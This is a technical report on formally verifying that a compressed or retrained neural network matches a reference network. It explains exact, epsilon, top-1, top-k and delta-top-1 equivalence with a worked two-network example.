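# Exact, epsilon and top-1 equivalence of neural networks, and how to decide them

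## Two networks and one input region

Equivalence verification is the part of neural network verification that compares two networks, a trusted reference network and a test network meant to replace it. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) call them R and T in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. The task is to prove that R and T behave alike on a stated set of inputs, or to find an input on which they do not.

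Whenever an engineer changes a network that already works, someone has to decide whether the new network T can replace the original network R. Pruning deletes connections or whole neurons. *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for checking compressed networks, assumes that pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, though in practice engineers often retrain afterwards. Quantization stores the network's numbers with fewer bits and usually keeps the architecture the same. In distillation, a small student network learns to imitate a large teacher. Plain retraining on new data can change every weight.

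Compression procedures do little to ensure that the compressed network agrees with the original on each input. *SimCert* (2026) formulates pruning as an optimization problem over the pruned network's accuracy on a dataset and a budget, neither of which measures this agreement. Teuber and colleagues noted in 2021 that most compression techniques lack a formal proof of correctness and rely on empirical evidence. In practice, that evidence comes from a test set.

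### What a test set leaves open

Two networks with equal accuracy can behave differently. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, two models that each score 50% on a binary task may disagree on every input, because each is right exactly where the other is wrong. Milder disagreement is common. In one comparison in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a language model scored 69.522% on a set of school mathematics problems both before and after 8-bit quantization, but 12.4% of its answers flipped.

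In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) looked for the same effect in 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. Gains and losses cancel in the total, most completely when the models are most alike, which is when people claim equivalence. Singh also audited 16 published equivalence claims. None stated a numerical tolerance in advance or came with the item-by-item outputs a reader would need to check the claim. These language models are far larger than the networks in the sections below, but gains and losses can cancel in the same way for any classifier.

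Whether the flips matter depends on how the model is used. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) lists cached outputs and regression tests across model versions as uses that need exact agreement with the original. A user who cares only about average accuracy can tolerate many flips, as long as those that correct errors offset those that introduce them.

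Comparing the two networks item by item fixes this problem, but a test set is finite and usually can't cover every input a deployed network may receive. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, recall Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Statistical methods can extend the results somewhat beyond the sample. According to Singh's tables, certifying that two models' accuracies on the knowledge benchmark MMLU differ by less than two percentage points takes about 2,164 items at typical rates of disagreement. This result concerns only the average over inputs like those in the sample. It doesn't rule out disagreement on any particular input, and the input that matters may be rare.

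Equivalence verification therefore replaces the sample with an input region, the set of all inputs on which the property is claimed to hold. The region is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input coordinate, or more generally a polytope, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Even a small box around one photograph contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier cannot test them all and instead uses the structure of the networks to decide whether the property holds.

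### ReLU networks and their cells

A ReLU network alternates affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which it applies to each coordinate separately. With L layers, weight matrices W_i and bias vectors b_i, the network f computes

h_0 = x

h_i = ReLU(W_i h_(i−1) + b_i), for i = 1, …, L−1

f(x) = W_L h_(L−1) + b_L

Each coordinate of a hidden vector h_i is a neuron, and the number that enters its ReLU is its pre-activation. The neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive, and ReLU passes the number through. It is off when its pre-activation is negative, and ReLU outputs 0. A neuron with a pre-activation of exactly zero may count as either on or off, because the output is 0 in both cases. The activation pattern of an input specifies whether each neuron is on or off.

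Now fix one activation pattern for R and T together, and ask which inputs produce it. In the first hidden layer every pre-activation is an affine function of x, so requiring a neuron to be on, or off, amounts to one linear inequality in x. On the inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, each ReLU either copies its argument or returns 0, and the layer's output is again affine in x. The pre-activations of the second hidden layer are then affine in x too, and their signs contribute further linear inequalities. The argument repeats up to the last layer of both networks. It ends with a set cut out of the input region by finitely many linear inequalities, on which

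R(x) = A_R x + a_R and T(x) = A_T x + a_T

for some fixed matrices and vectors. This set, the inputs that share one activation pattern in both networks, is a cell. On a cell the difference between the networks is

R(x) − T(x) = (A_R − A_T) x + (a_R − a_T),

which is affine as well.

Every input has some pattern, so the cells cover the whole region. There are finitely many cells, because n neurons allow at most 2^n patterns. Two networks with 18 hidden neurons between them allow at most 262,144. Usually far fewer occur, since many neurons never change state within the region. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) sorts neurons by bounds on the pre-activation. A neuron is off throughout the region if its upper bound is negative, on throughout if its lower bound is positive, and treated as unstable otherwise. Strictly, an unstable neuron is on for some inputs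 in the region and off for others, so loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable. Only unstable neurons increase the number of possible patterns, so if five of the 18 are unstable, at most 32 patterns remain.

On a single cell, linear programming can find how far apart R and T can get in a given output, because the cell is a polytope and the difference is affine. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression in several real variables, subject to linear inequalities. It can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and solvers routinely handle large ones. Over the whole region, finding the largest difference is not a linear program. Bunel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the ReLU constraints, which turn a linear program into a much harder problem, and note that only linear programs are left once a search has fixed the state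 of every ReLU.

All the complete methods in this report rely on this fact. Mixed-integer programming records each neuron's state in a binary variable, SMT and SAT solvers treat the states as choices in a logical search, and path enumeration builds the cells one at a time. The methods differ mainly in how many patterns they skip.

### Counterexamples and verdicts

The property to decide may be that R and T give identical outputs, that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other, or that they always choose the same class. In each case, a counterexample is an input in the region for which the property fails. Checking a counterexample takes little computation, since it only requires running both networks on that input and comparing the results.

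Solvers commonly take the negation of the property as their query. In VNN-LIB, the query language that most of these tools share, the user writes the conditions a counterexample would have to meet. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the query as satisfiable if some input meets all the conditions and as unsatisfiable otherwise. An "unsatisfiable" result, often shortened to "unsat", therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

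A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every instance, given enough time. Two entrants in VNN-COMP 2026, the field's annual competition, illustrate the difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reprints each team's description of its tool. SobolBox evaluates the network at many sampled inputs, searches for the extremes of its outputs, and reports "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so the tool's author calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed, which may be looser than necessary. If the limits exclude a violation, the property holds. If they do not, and a quick search finds no counterexample, the tool returns "unknown", which makes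 it sound but incomplete.

A tool can give wrong results even if its method is sound in theory. The competition report lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including 14 for SuperSimple and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Many solvers also treat a network as a function of real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, as Roy and colleagues point out. The definitions in this section use real numbers.

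The condition "given enough time" also matters. According to the same competition report, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of a set of 60,000 single-network queries about image classifiers undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Some of this difficulty comes from engineering, but some seems inherent to the problem, and two terms from complexity theory describe the inherent part.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, though finding that evidence may take very long. Whether R and T disagree at some input in the region is an NP question, since the input itself can serve as the evidence. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has short, quickly checkable evidence. Whether R and T are equivalent on the region is a coNP question, since a counterexample proves a "no". A "yes" may have no comparably short proof. The hardest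 problems in the two classes are called NP-complete and coNP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for its entire class. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists.

### Joining the networks

Many verifiers accept only one network. The standard workaround is to combine R and T into a product network, which feeds the same input to both and outputs both results or their difference. Teuber and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to product programs in software verification. The first layer stacks the first-layer matrices of R and T, so that both receive the same x. Each later hidden layer holds the two networks' matrices as separate diagonal blocks, with zeros elsewhere, so that neither network's neurons influence the other's. A last layer subtracts T's outputs from R's. If one network has fewer layers, identity layers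 can fill the gap because the outputs of hidden neurons are never negative, so an extra ReLU leaves them unchanged.

Current work uses this construction under various names. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pairs a full model with a smaller circuit extracted from it, concatenates their outputs, and calls the result a Siamese network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most approaches to properties involving several runs of one network use copies of it in the same way.

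Combining R and T into a product network produces larger matrices, which is partly why Teuber and colleagues rejected the construction in their 2021 work. They preferred to send each set of inputs through R and then through T. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between the two halves, and that nobody deploys the merged file. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore allows a query to involve several networks and to declare one "isomorphic-to" another, meaning that the two have the same graph but possibly different weights, as after retraining or quantization. The product network is still convenient for explaining the methods because it turns a question about two functions into a question about one.

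### The running example

One small pair of networks will serve for the rest of the text. The input is a single number x, and the input region is the interval from 0 to 2. There are two outputs, one score for each of two classes. The reference network has two hidden neurons:

R(x) = (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), 0.8)

The test network has one:

T_c(x) = (1 − c · ReLU(1 − x), 0.8)

The second score is the constant 0.8 in both networks. Compression may alter the weight c. T_1 has c = 1, and T_0.9 is the network that results if, for example, a coarser number format changes c to 0.9.

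The second output of the product network is always 0, and its first output is

D_c(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 + c · ReLU(1 − x).

Its three hidden neurons have the pre-activations x, x − 1 and 1 − x. The pre-activation x is never negative on the region, so that neuron is stable and counts as on everywhere. The other two are unstable, and both change state at x = 1. Three neurons allow eight patterns, but only two of them fill an interval:

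| Cell | ReLU(x) in R | ReLU(x − 1) in R | ReLU(1 − x) in T_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | on | off | on |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | on | on | off |

Any other pattern can occur only at the points 0 and 1, where a pre-activation is zero, and the two cells contain those points. The weight c does not affect where the cells lie, because it acts after the ReLU.

To evaluate the networks at an input, substitute it into the formulas. At x = 0.5 the first output of R is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the first output of T_0.9 is 1 − 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. The values at four inputs are:

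| x | R(x) | T_1(x) | T_0.9(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.8) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.55, 0.8) |
| 1 | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) |
| 2 | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) |

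## Choosing the property: exact, epsilon or top-1

The first output of T_0.9 is 0.1 too high at x = 0. Whether T_0.9 can still replace R depends on whether its users need exact, epsilon or top-1 equivalence.

### The three definitions

In what follows, X is the input region, both networks have m outputs, and R(x)_i is the i-th output of R at x.

R and T are exactly equivalent on X if

R(x) = T(x) for every x in X.

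Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) gave this definition for all feed-forward networks in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*. They meant it for comparing preprocessing as well as altered networks. For example, to check whether the order of blurring and rotating an image matters, R and T can be the same network with the two steps applied in different orders. Their verifier handled binarized networks, whose weights and activations are mostly −1 or 1 and whose last layer outputs only the index of the highest score. Two such networks give the same output exactly when they choose the same class, so exact and top-1 equivalence are the same for them.

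R and T are epsilon-equivalent on X, for a norm ‖·‖ and a tolerance ε > 0, if

‖R(x) − T(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.

A norm condenses the m output differences into one number. With a single output, the norm is the absolute value, and Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) used this form in *ReluDiff* for two networks with the same structure but different weights. In *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020) allowed the structures to differ. They relaxed exact equality because training is so random that two networks are unlikely to compute the same function, even with the same layers and training data.

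The definition compares the outputs at the same x, so knowing the range of each network's outputs is not enough. Paulsen and colleagues give the example of 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. These never differ by more than 0.1, but subtracting one range from the other only shows that the difference lies between −4.1 and 4.1.

R and T are top-1 equivalent on X if

argmax_i R(x)_i = argmax_i T(x)_i for every x in X,

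where argmax is the index of the largest output, that is, the chosen class. Kleine Büning and colleagues call this one-hot equivalence, and Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, call it argmax equivalence. The formula is incomplete until someone specifies what argmax returns when two outputs tie, and the choice has consequences that a later part of this section works out.

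For the running pair, the first output of R on the cell 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is x, and that of T_c is 1 − c(1 − x). The difference is therefore

D_c(x) = −(1 − c)(1 − x) for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and D_c(x) = 0 for 1 ≤ x ≤ 2.

The difference between T_c and R has its largest absolute value, |1 − c|, at x = 0. T_c is therefore exactly equivalent to R only when c = 1, and T_0.9 stays within 0.1 of R.

### Strict and non-strict bounds

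Whether "within 0.1" counts as epsilon-equivalence with ε = 0.1 depends on whether the inequality is strict. The definition above uses "less than", as do Paulsen and colleagues, Eleftheriadis and colleagues, and both papers by Teuber and colleagues. Kleine Büning and colleagues allow the difference to equal ε. T_0.9 differs from R by exactly 0.1 at x = 0, so with ε = 0.1 it fails the strict version at that one input and passes the non-strict one. With any larger ε, it passes both.

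Some papers mix strict and non-strict bounds. Teuber and colleagues (2024) define the property with a strict bound, but their soundness lemma guarantees only a difference of at most ε. The distinction matters only when the largest difference equals ε exactly, which can happen when the weights and tolerance are round numbers.

The sign also affects how epsilon-equivalence relates to exact equivalence. In the non-strict version, ε = 0 gives exact equivalence. In the strict version, no pair of networks can satisfy ε = 0, because a norm is never negative, so exact equivalence means epsilon-equivalence for every positive ε. A proof for one ε, however small, does not rule out a smaller difference. Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with itself as a sanity check. Their tool could prove that the difference was below an arbitrarily small ε in less than a second, whereas ReluVal, an earlier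 single-network verifier, ran out of time after several hours on a combined network.

### Matching the property to the use

Exact equivalence suits changes that should leave the function untouched, such as deleting a neuron that never turns on or reorganizing a computation for different hardware. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) asks whether two computation graphs realize the same function. An exact result holds however the outputs will be used, but rounding or retraining the weights usually breaks exact equivalence. In the running family, even T_0.999 does not satisfy it.

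Epsilon-equivalence suits networks that output a quantity, as in regression, where a small error is usually acceptable and a large one is not. Teuber and colleagues (2021) recommend it for regression and top-1 equivalence for classification. Epsilon-equivalence also suits a controller that outputs a number such as a steering angle, because an engineer can treat a known worst-case error as a bounded disturbance and design for it. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) applies the same idea to a network that approximates a dynamical system, and searches for a state at which the two differ by more than ε.

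The tolerance needs its own justification. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* allows it to come from either the largest error observed in training or the application's requirements. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest inspecting counterexamples one at a time and deciding whether a user would call the outputs equivalent. For an acceptance test, the application's requirements are the better source, because a tolerance taken from observed errors is fitted to the network being tested. Inspecting counterexamples can cause the same problem unless someone fixes the tolerance before testing the final candidate.

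For a classifier whose user sees only the label, top-1 equivalence is the natural requirement. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) quantizes a network under this requirement. A genetic algorithm proposes a number of bits for each layer, and a verifier then searches for an input that the quantized and original networks classify differently. If the verifier finds one, the next proposal must give that input the same class as the original network does.

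Controllers sometimes choose from a fixed list of actions, in which case either epsilon or top-1 equivalence may be appropriate. The ACAS networks for aircraft collision avoidance have five outputs, which determine the advisory that the pilot or aircraft receives. Matos and colleagues tested quantized versions for top-1 equivalence, while Teuber and colleagues (2024) tested pruned versions for epsilon-equivalence with ε = 0.05. Top-1 equivalence is suitable if only the advisory leaves the system, but if another component uses the scores, for example to combine them with scores from a second sensor, their values matter too.

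### Which norm, and which outputs

Write v = R(x) − T(x) for the vector of differences at one input. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define epsilon-equivalence for three norms:

- L1: ‖v‖_1 = |v_1| + … + |v_m|, the total change
- L2: ‖v‖_2 = √(v_1² + … + v_m²), the Euclidean length of the change
- L-infinity: ‖v‖_∞ = the largest of |v_1|, …, |v_m|

For every v with m entries,

‖v‖_∞ ≤ ‖v‖_2 ≤ ‖v‖_1 ≤ m · ‖v‖_∞ and ‖v‖_2 ≤ √m · ‖v‖_∞.

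At the same numerical tolerance, L1 is therefore the strictest of the three norms and L-infinity the most permissive. If each of a network's ten outputs shifts by 0.1, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.1, the L2 norm is about 0.32 and the L1 norm is 1. So when two networks are said to agree "to within 0.1", the size of the difference can vary by a factor of ten depending on the norm, which may not be stated. For a thousand classes, the factor is a thousand. In the running pair, the second output never changes, so all three norms give the same value.

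L-infinity is convenient when each output has to stay accurate on its own. It is also easy to check, because the largest deviation can be found one output at a time. Teuber and colleagues (2021) do this by solving one optimization problem per output. L1 instead limits the total change across outputs. Kleine Büning and colleagues use only L1 and L-infinity because both are piecewise linear and fit into a mixed-integer linear program, unlike L2, which involves squares. None of the three norms makes much sense for outputs in different units, such as metres and degrees, unless the outputs are first rescaled or given separate tolerances.

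Implementations may check a narrower property than the published definition. When Teuber and colleagues (2024) compared their tool with NeuroDiff, the successor to ReluDiff, they found that NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, usually that of the predicted class, so they had to run a separate comparison for this property. The difference is serious for a classifier, because another score may still rise past the winning one even if the winning score is guaranteed to stay almost constant.

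#### Tolerances on softmax probabilities

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which converts the scores z_1, …, z_m into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_m)).

Softmax turns the scores into values that people often read as probabilities, and a tolerance on these values differs from a tolerance on the scores. At x = 0, the scores of R are (0, 0.8), which give the first class a probability of 0.310. The scores of T_0.9 are (0.1, 0.8), which give it a probability of 0.332. The first score therefore differs by 0.1, but the probability differs by only 0.022. If no score moves by more than ε, no probability moves by more than ε/2, because the absolute values of the partial derivatives of the i-th probability p_i with respect to the scores add up to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2.

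A small difference in probabilities does not imply a small difference in scores. The scores (10, 0) and (20, 0) differ by 10, but their probabilities differ by less than 0.00005, and adding the same constant to all scores does not change the probabilities at all. A tolerance on probabilities is therefore a weaker guarantee than a tolerance on scores at the same ε. Any two networks satisfy an L-infinity tolerance above 1 on probabilities, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A tolerance on probabilities is the right choice if users act on the probabilities.

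Probabilities are also harder to verify. Kleine Büning and colleagues point out that mixed-integer linear programs cannot express the exponentials in softmax exactly, and Eleftheriadis and colleagues report that most SAT and SMT solvers cannot handle them either. Top-1 equivalence avoids this problem because softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier can leave it out and compare the scores directly.

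### Why neither relaxed property implies the other

Exact equivalence implies epsilon-equivalence for every positive ε. It also implies top-1 equivalence if both networks break ties the same way. Neither epsilon-equivalence nor top-1 equivalence implies the other.

T_0.9 stays within 0.1 of R on the whole region, but the two can still predict different classes. At x = 0.79, R has scores (0.79, 0.8) and predicts the second class, while T_0.9 has a first score of 1 − 0.9 · 0.21 = 0.811 and predicts the first. The outputs differ by only 0.021 at this input, which is enough to change the class because R's two scores are 0.01 apart.

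Conversely, top-1 equivalent networks can have very different outputs. Multiplying both outputs of R by 10 leaves every class the same, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the order. But for x ≥ 1, the first output rises from 1 to 10, a change of 9. Confidence changes too, and at x = 2 softmax gives the winning class a probability of 0.55 in R and 0.88 in the scaled network. A system that passes uncertain cases to a human would treat the two networks very differently.

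Epsilon-equivalence and top-1 equivalence can also have different answers for the same query on trained networks, as Teuber and colleagues (2024) found when they cross-checked their results on classifiers of handwritten digits.

Top-1 equivalence is very demanding on a region that contains one of R's decision boundaries, where the chosen class changes, even though it ignores nearly everything about the outputs. R changes class at x = 0.8, where its scores tie. For any c between 0 and 1, the first score of T_c at that point is 1 − 0.2c, which is above 0.8. It is still above 0.8 slightly to the left, where R chooses the second class. So every such T_c fails, even T_0.999, whose outputs never differ from R's by more than 0.001. Top-1 equivalence requires the decision boundary to stay in exactly the same place. Teuber and colleagues (2024) therefore consider it typically impossible to prove for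 pruned networks on large parts of the input space.

### The margin that protects a class

Epsilon-equivalence does protect the class wherever R is decisive enough. Suppose R chooses class k at x, and every output moves by less than ε. For any other class j,

T(x)_k > R(x)_k − ε and T(x)_j < R(x)_j + ε,

and subtracting these gives

T(x)_k − T(x)_j > R(x)_k − R(x)_j − 2ε.

The margin of R at x is the gap between its highest and second-highest outputs. If each output of T differs from the corresponding output of R by less than ε, the gap between any two outputs shrinks by less than 2ε. A margin of at least 2ε therefore guarantees that R's top class, k, is also the only top class of T. If the outputs can differ by exactly ε, the margin has to exceed 2ε, because at exactly 2ε R's top two classes could tie in T.

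The factor 2 is necessary for L-infinity. For example, if the scores are (0.595, 0.405) in R and (0.499, 0.501) in T, each score has moved by 0.096, less than a tolerance of 0.1, but the class has changed despite a margin of 0.19. Under L1, a margin of ε is enough because the changes in the two competing scores add up to less than ε. Under L2, a margin of √2 · ε is enough.

In the running example, the margin of R is |x − 0.8| on the cell 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.2 on the other cell. T_0.9 satisfies the non-strict L-infinity bound with ε = 0.1, so the rule guarantees the same class where the margin exceeds 0.2, which is for x < 0.6. The L1 bound is also 0.1, but it guarantees the same class wherever the margin exceeds 0.1, which is for x < 0.7 and x > 0.9. This leaves only the stretch from 0.7 to 0.9 without a guarantee, and it contains the counterexample at 0.79. The networks agree on most of that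 stretch too, but the rule can't guarantee this because it assumes the worst change at every input.

This calculation is a quick way to judge a published tolerance. The digit benchmark that Teuber and colleagues took from earlier work uses ε = 1, so a proof guarantees that both networks choose the same class only for inputs where R's scores have a margin of at least 2.

The argument also works with R and T exchanged. If the networks are epsilon-equivalent in L-infinity and T has a margin of at least 2ε at some input, then R predicts the same class there. This version is more useful after deployment, when only T may be running. The system can compute T's margin for each input and send the input to R, or to a person, when the margin is below 2ε.

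### Chains of updates

Engineers usually replace a network more than once. If each version is equivalent to the one before, the latest is guaranteed to be equivalent to the first only if the relation is transitive, meaning that whenever A is equivalent to B and B to C, A is equivalent to C. A relation that is transitive, symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is to A) and reflexive (every network is equivalent to itself) is an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense, and it sorts all networks into separate classes.

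Exact equivalence is an equivalence relation because equality is one. The verifier in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* relies on this property to group the operations of both computation graphs into equivalence classes. If the verifier used a tolerance instead of equality, one operation could be close to two others that are not close to each other, and it could not form the classes consistently.

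Epsilon-equivalence is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, as Kleine Büning et al. and Eleftheriadis et al. note. In the running family, two networks T_a and T_b differ by |a − b| · (1 − x) on the first cell, so they differ by at most |a − b|, which is reached at x = 0. With ε = 0.1, T_1 is equivalent to T_0.92, and T_0.92 is equivalent to T_0.84, since each pair differs by at most 0.08. But T_1 and T_0.84 differ by 0.16 at x = 0, so they are not equivalent.

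The error over a longer chain is still bounded. If N_0, N_1, …, N_n are successive versions, the triangle inequality gives

‖N_0(x) − N_n(x)‖ ≤ ‖N_0(x) − N_1(x)‖ + … + ‖N_(n−1)(x) − N_n(x)‖ < n · ε.

No better bound holds in general, because small changes in the same direction add up. Ten updates that each lower c by 0.08 lead from T_1 to T_0.2, and the difference at x = 0 grows to 0.8, although each update would pass a check with ε = 0.1. By the margin rule, after n such updates the proofs guarantee an unchanged class only for inputs where N_0 had a margin of at least 2nε.

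The simplest remedy is to compare every new version with the original R, as CEG4N does with each quantization it proposes. If R is no longer available, a team can divide its total tolerance among the planned updates, or it can add up the bounds it has proved. For the two updates above, adding the proved bounds gives 0.16 instead of 0.2. All the proofs must use the same norm, and the combined bound holds only for inputs that every proof covers.

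### Ties

Top-1 equivalence avoids this accumulation only under some treatments of ties. Consider three networks that ignore their input. A always outputs (1, 0), B always outputs (0, 0), and C always outputs (0, 1). A chooses the first class and C the second. B has two top classes, so its relation to A and C depends on the rule:

| Condition | A, then B | B, then C | A, then C | Symmetric | Transitive |
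|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class after a fixed tie-break (lowest index wins) | holds | fails | fails | yes | yes |
| Every top class of the former is a top class of the latter | holds | fails | fails | no | yes |
| The two share some top class | holds | holds | fails | yes | no |
| Both have the same set of top classes | fails | fails | fails | yes | yes |

With a fixed tie-break, each network assigns exactly one label to each input, and two networks are top-1 equivalent if their labels match on every input. This is an equivalence relation, so if each network in a chain is equivalent to the next, the first and last assign the same labels, however long the chain is. Eleftheriadis and colleagues break ties in favor of the lowest index. If ties went to the highest index instead, B would match C and not A, so whether two networks count as equivalent can depend on the convention, even though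 each convention is consistent.

Teuber and colleagues (2024) first write the property as an equality of argmax values and then spell it out as the condition that every top class of R is a top class of T. The two statements agree when there are no ties. The spelled-out condition is transitive, because it requires one set of classes to contain another, but it is not symmetric. It holds when R = A and T = B, and fails when the two are swapped. The direction that holds is arguably the riskier one, because if the deployed code resolves ties in favour of the highest index, B outputs the second class where A always outputs the first. A proof of this condition therefore guarantees the same label only if T has no ties or breaks them in favour of the class R outputs.

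If two networks count as equivalent when they share at least one top class, the relation is symmetric but not transitive. A network B can match both A and C even if A and C never share a top class.

Other authors exclude ties. Narodytska and colleagues assume for simplicity that each network's scores have a strict order. Kleine Büning and colleagues require R to have a unique highest output, which exempts every input on which R ties. This exemption also makes the relation non-transitive. For example, A passes against B if a shared first place in B counts, and B passes against C because B never has a unique top class, but A fails against C. Matos and colleagues state top-1 equivalence without any rule for ties.

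How much this matters depends on how many inputs produce a tie. In the running example, R ties only at x = 0.8. Measuring disagreement by probability, as *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (2025) does, disregards such isolated points. The paper treats two classifiers as equivalent when the distance between them, based on the probability of disagreement, is zero. This is an equivalence relation, but it ignores every disagreement of probability zero, so it gives no guarantee for an individual input. Ties can also cover an entire cell of a ReLU network. If every neuron in the last hidden layer is off, the network outputs only its last bias vector, so two equal biases produce a tie. Quantized and binarized networks may compute integer scores, which make ties more likely. It is safest to verify the tie-break that the deployed code uses.

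### Top-k equivalence

Two different relaxations share the name "top-k". Kleine Büning and colleagues call T top-k equivalent to R if the unique top class of R is always among the k highest outputs of T. Eleftheriadis and colleagues instead require the first k places in the two rankings to match in order, which they call top-k argsort equivalence. A larger k weakens the first requirement but strengthens the second. For k = 1, both reduce to top-1 equivalence, apart from ties.

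Suppose R ranks three classes in the order a, b, c, and T ranks them b, a, c. With k = 2, the pair satisfies the first definition, because R's top class, a, is in T's top two, but it violates the second. Readers therefore have to check which definition a claim of "top-5 equivalence" uses.

Kleine Büning and colleagues defend their version by arguing that a network that passes makes only sensible errors. That standard is reasonable when a person picks from a short list of suggestions, as in a search for plant species, but poor when software acts on the first entry, because T may choose a different class from R on every input and still pass. With two classes and k = 2, every network meets the condition, so any network would be top-2 equivalent to R in the running example.

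Their version is also neither symmetric nor transitive for k > 1, which causes problems over repeated updates. Suppose N_0 ranks the classes a, b, c, N_1 ranks them b, a, c, and N_2 ranks them c, b, a. Each update is top-2 equivalent to its predecessor, but after two updates the original first choice is last. With epsilon-equivalence, the difference from the original outputs grows by at most ε per update. Their version has no comparable limit, and with a hundred classes, two updates could move the first choice to hundredth place.

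Top-k argsort equivalence is an equivalence relation because a fixed tie-break gives each network a unique ranking for every input. It suits products that display results in order. However, it adds new boundaries. For k = 5, the property fails if two results with almost equal scores swap fourth and fifth place, though few users would notice.

### Delta-top-1 equivalence

Most top-1 failures after a small change should occur where R itself is nearly undecided. Teuber and colleagues (2024) therefore propose to require agreement only where R is confident. For a threshold δ of at least 1/2, T is delta-top-1 equivalent to R on a region if the two are top-1 equivalent on those inputs of the region for which

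softmax(R(x))_i ≥ δ for some class i.

The confidence threshold translates into a margin. If softmax gives class i a probability of at least δ, then rearranging the definition of softmax yields

(1 − δ) · e^(z_i) ≥ δ · (the sum of e^(z_j) over all other classes j) ≥ δ · e^(z_j) for each such j,

and taking logarithms gives

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

A confidence of 0.9 implies a margin of at least ln 9, about 2.2, and a confidence of 0.99 implies a margin of at least about 4.6. The verifier replaces the softmax condition with this linear condition on the margin. The two conditions are equivalent for two classes, but with more classes the linear one admits additional inputs. With ten classes, for example, if the top logit exceeds nine equal logits by ln 9, the confidence is only 0.5. Proofs remain sound because they cover these additional inputs as well as the required ones, but a reported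 counterexample may have a confidence below the threshold, which makes it invalid.

The margin rule connects delta-top-1 equivalence to epsilon-equivalence. If every score that feeds the softmax changes by less than ε, the top class stays the same whenever ln(δ / (1 − δ)) ≥ 2ε, that is, when δ ≥ 1 / (1 + e^(−2ε)). A proof of epsilon-equivalence for these scores with ε = 1 therefore also proves delta-top-1 equivalence for every δ of about 0.88 or more.

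The main argument for the property is that it can hold on large regions, where full top-1 equivalence almost never does. It also relies on the confidence of R, which its users already trust, rather than that of the new network T. But it guarantees nothing where R's confidence is below δ, so the user has to know how much of the region the guarantee covers. For δ = 0.6 the required margin is about 0.41. R and T_0.9 satisfy the property, but R reaches this confidence only for x up to about 0.39, a fifth of the region. For δ = 0.7 no input qualifies, because R's confidence never exceeds 0.69, so every network satisfies the property, including one that always predicts the first class.

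The set of inputs the guarantee covers thus depends on the scale of R's scores. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes no class but raises the confidence everywhere except where the scores tie, so the same δ would cover far more inputs. The threshold has a clear meaning only if R is calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 90 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.9. Teuber and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a confidence-based property may hold trivially at high thresholds. They suggest calibration as a remedy but treat R's confidence as trustworthy in their own work.

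Delta-top-1 equivalence is neither symmetric nor transitive. Take δ = 0.9 and three networks with constant scores (5, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 5). The second passes against the first because both choose the same class. The third passes against the second because the second is only about 52 percent confident, which is below δ, so the third doesn't have to agree with it. But the third fails against the first, because both are 99 percent confident and they disagree on every input. As with epsilon-equivalence, each new version needs a direct comparison with the original.

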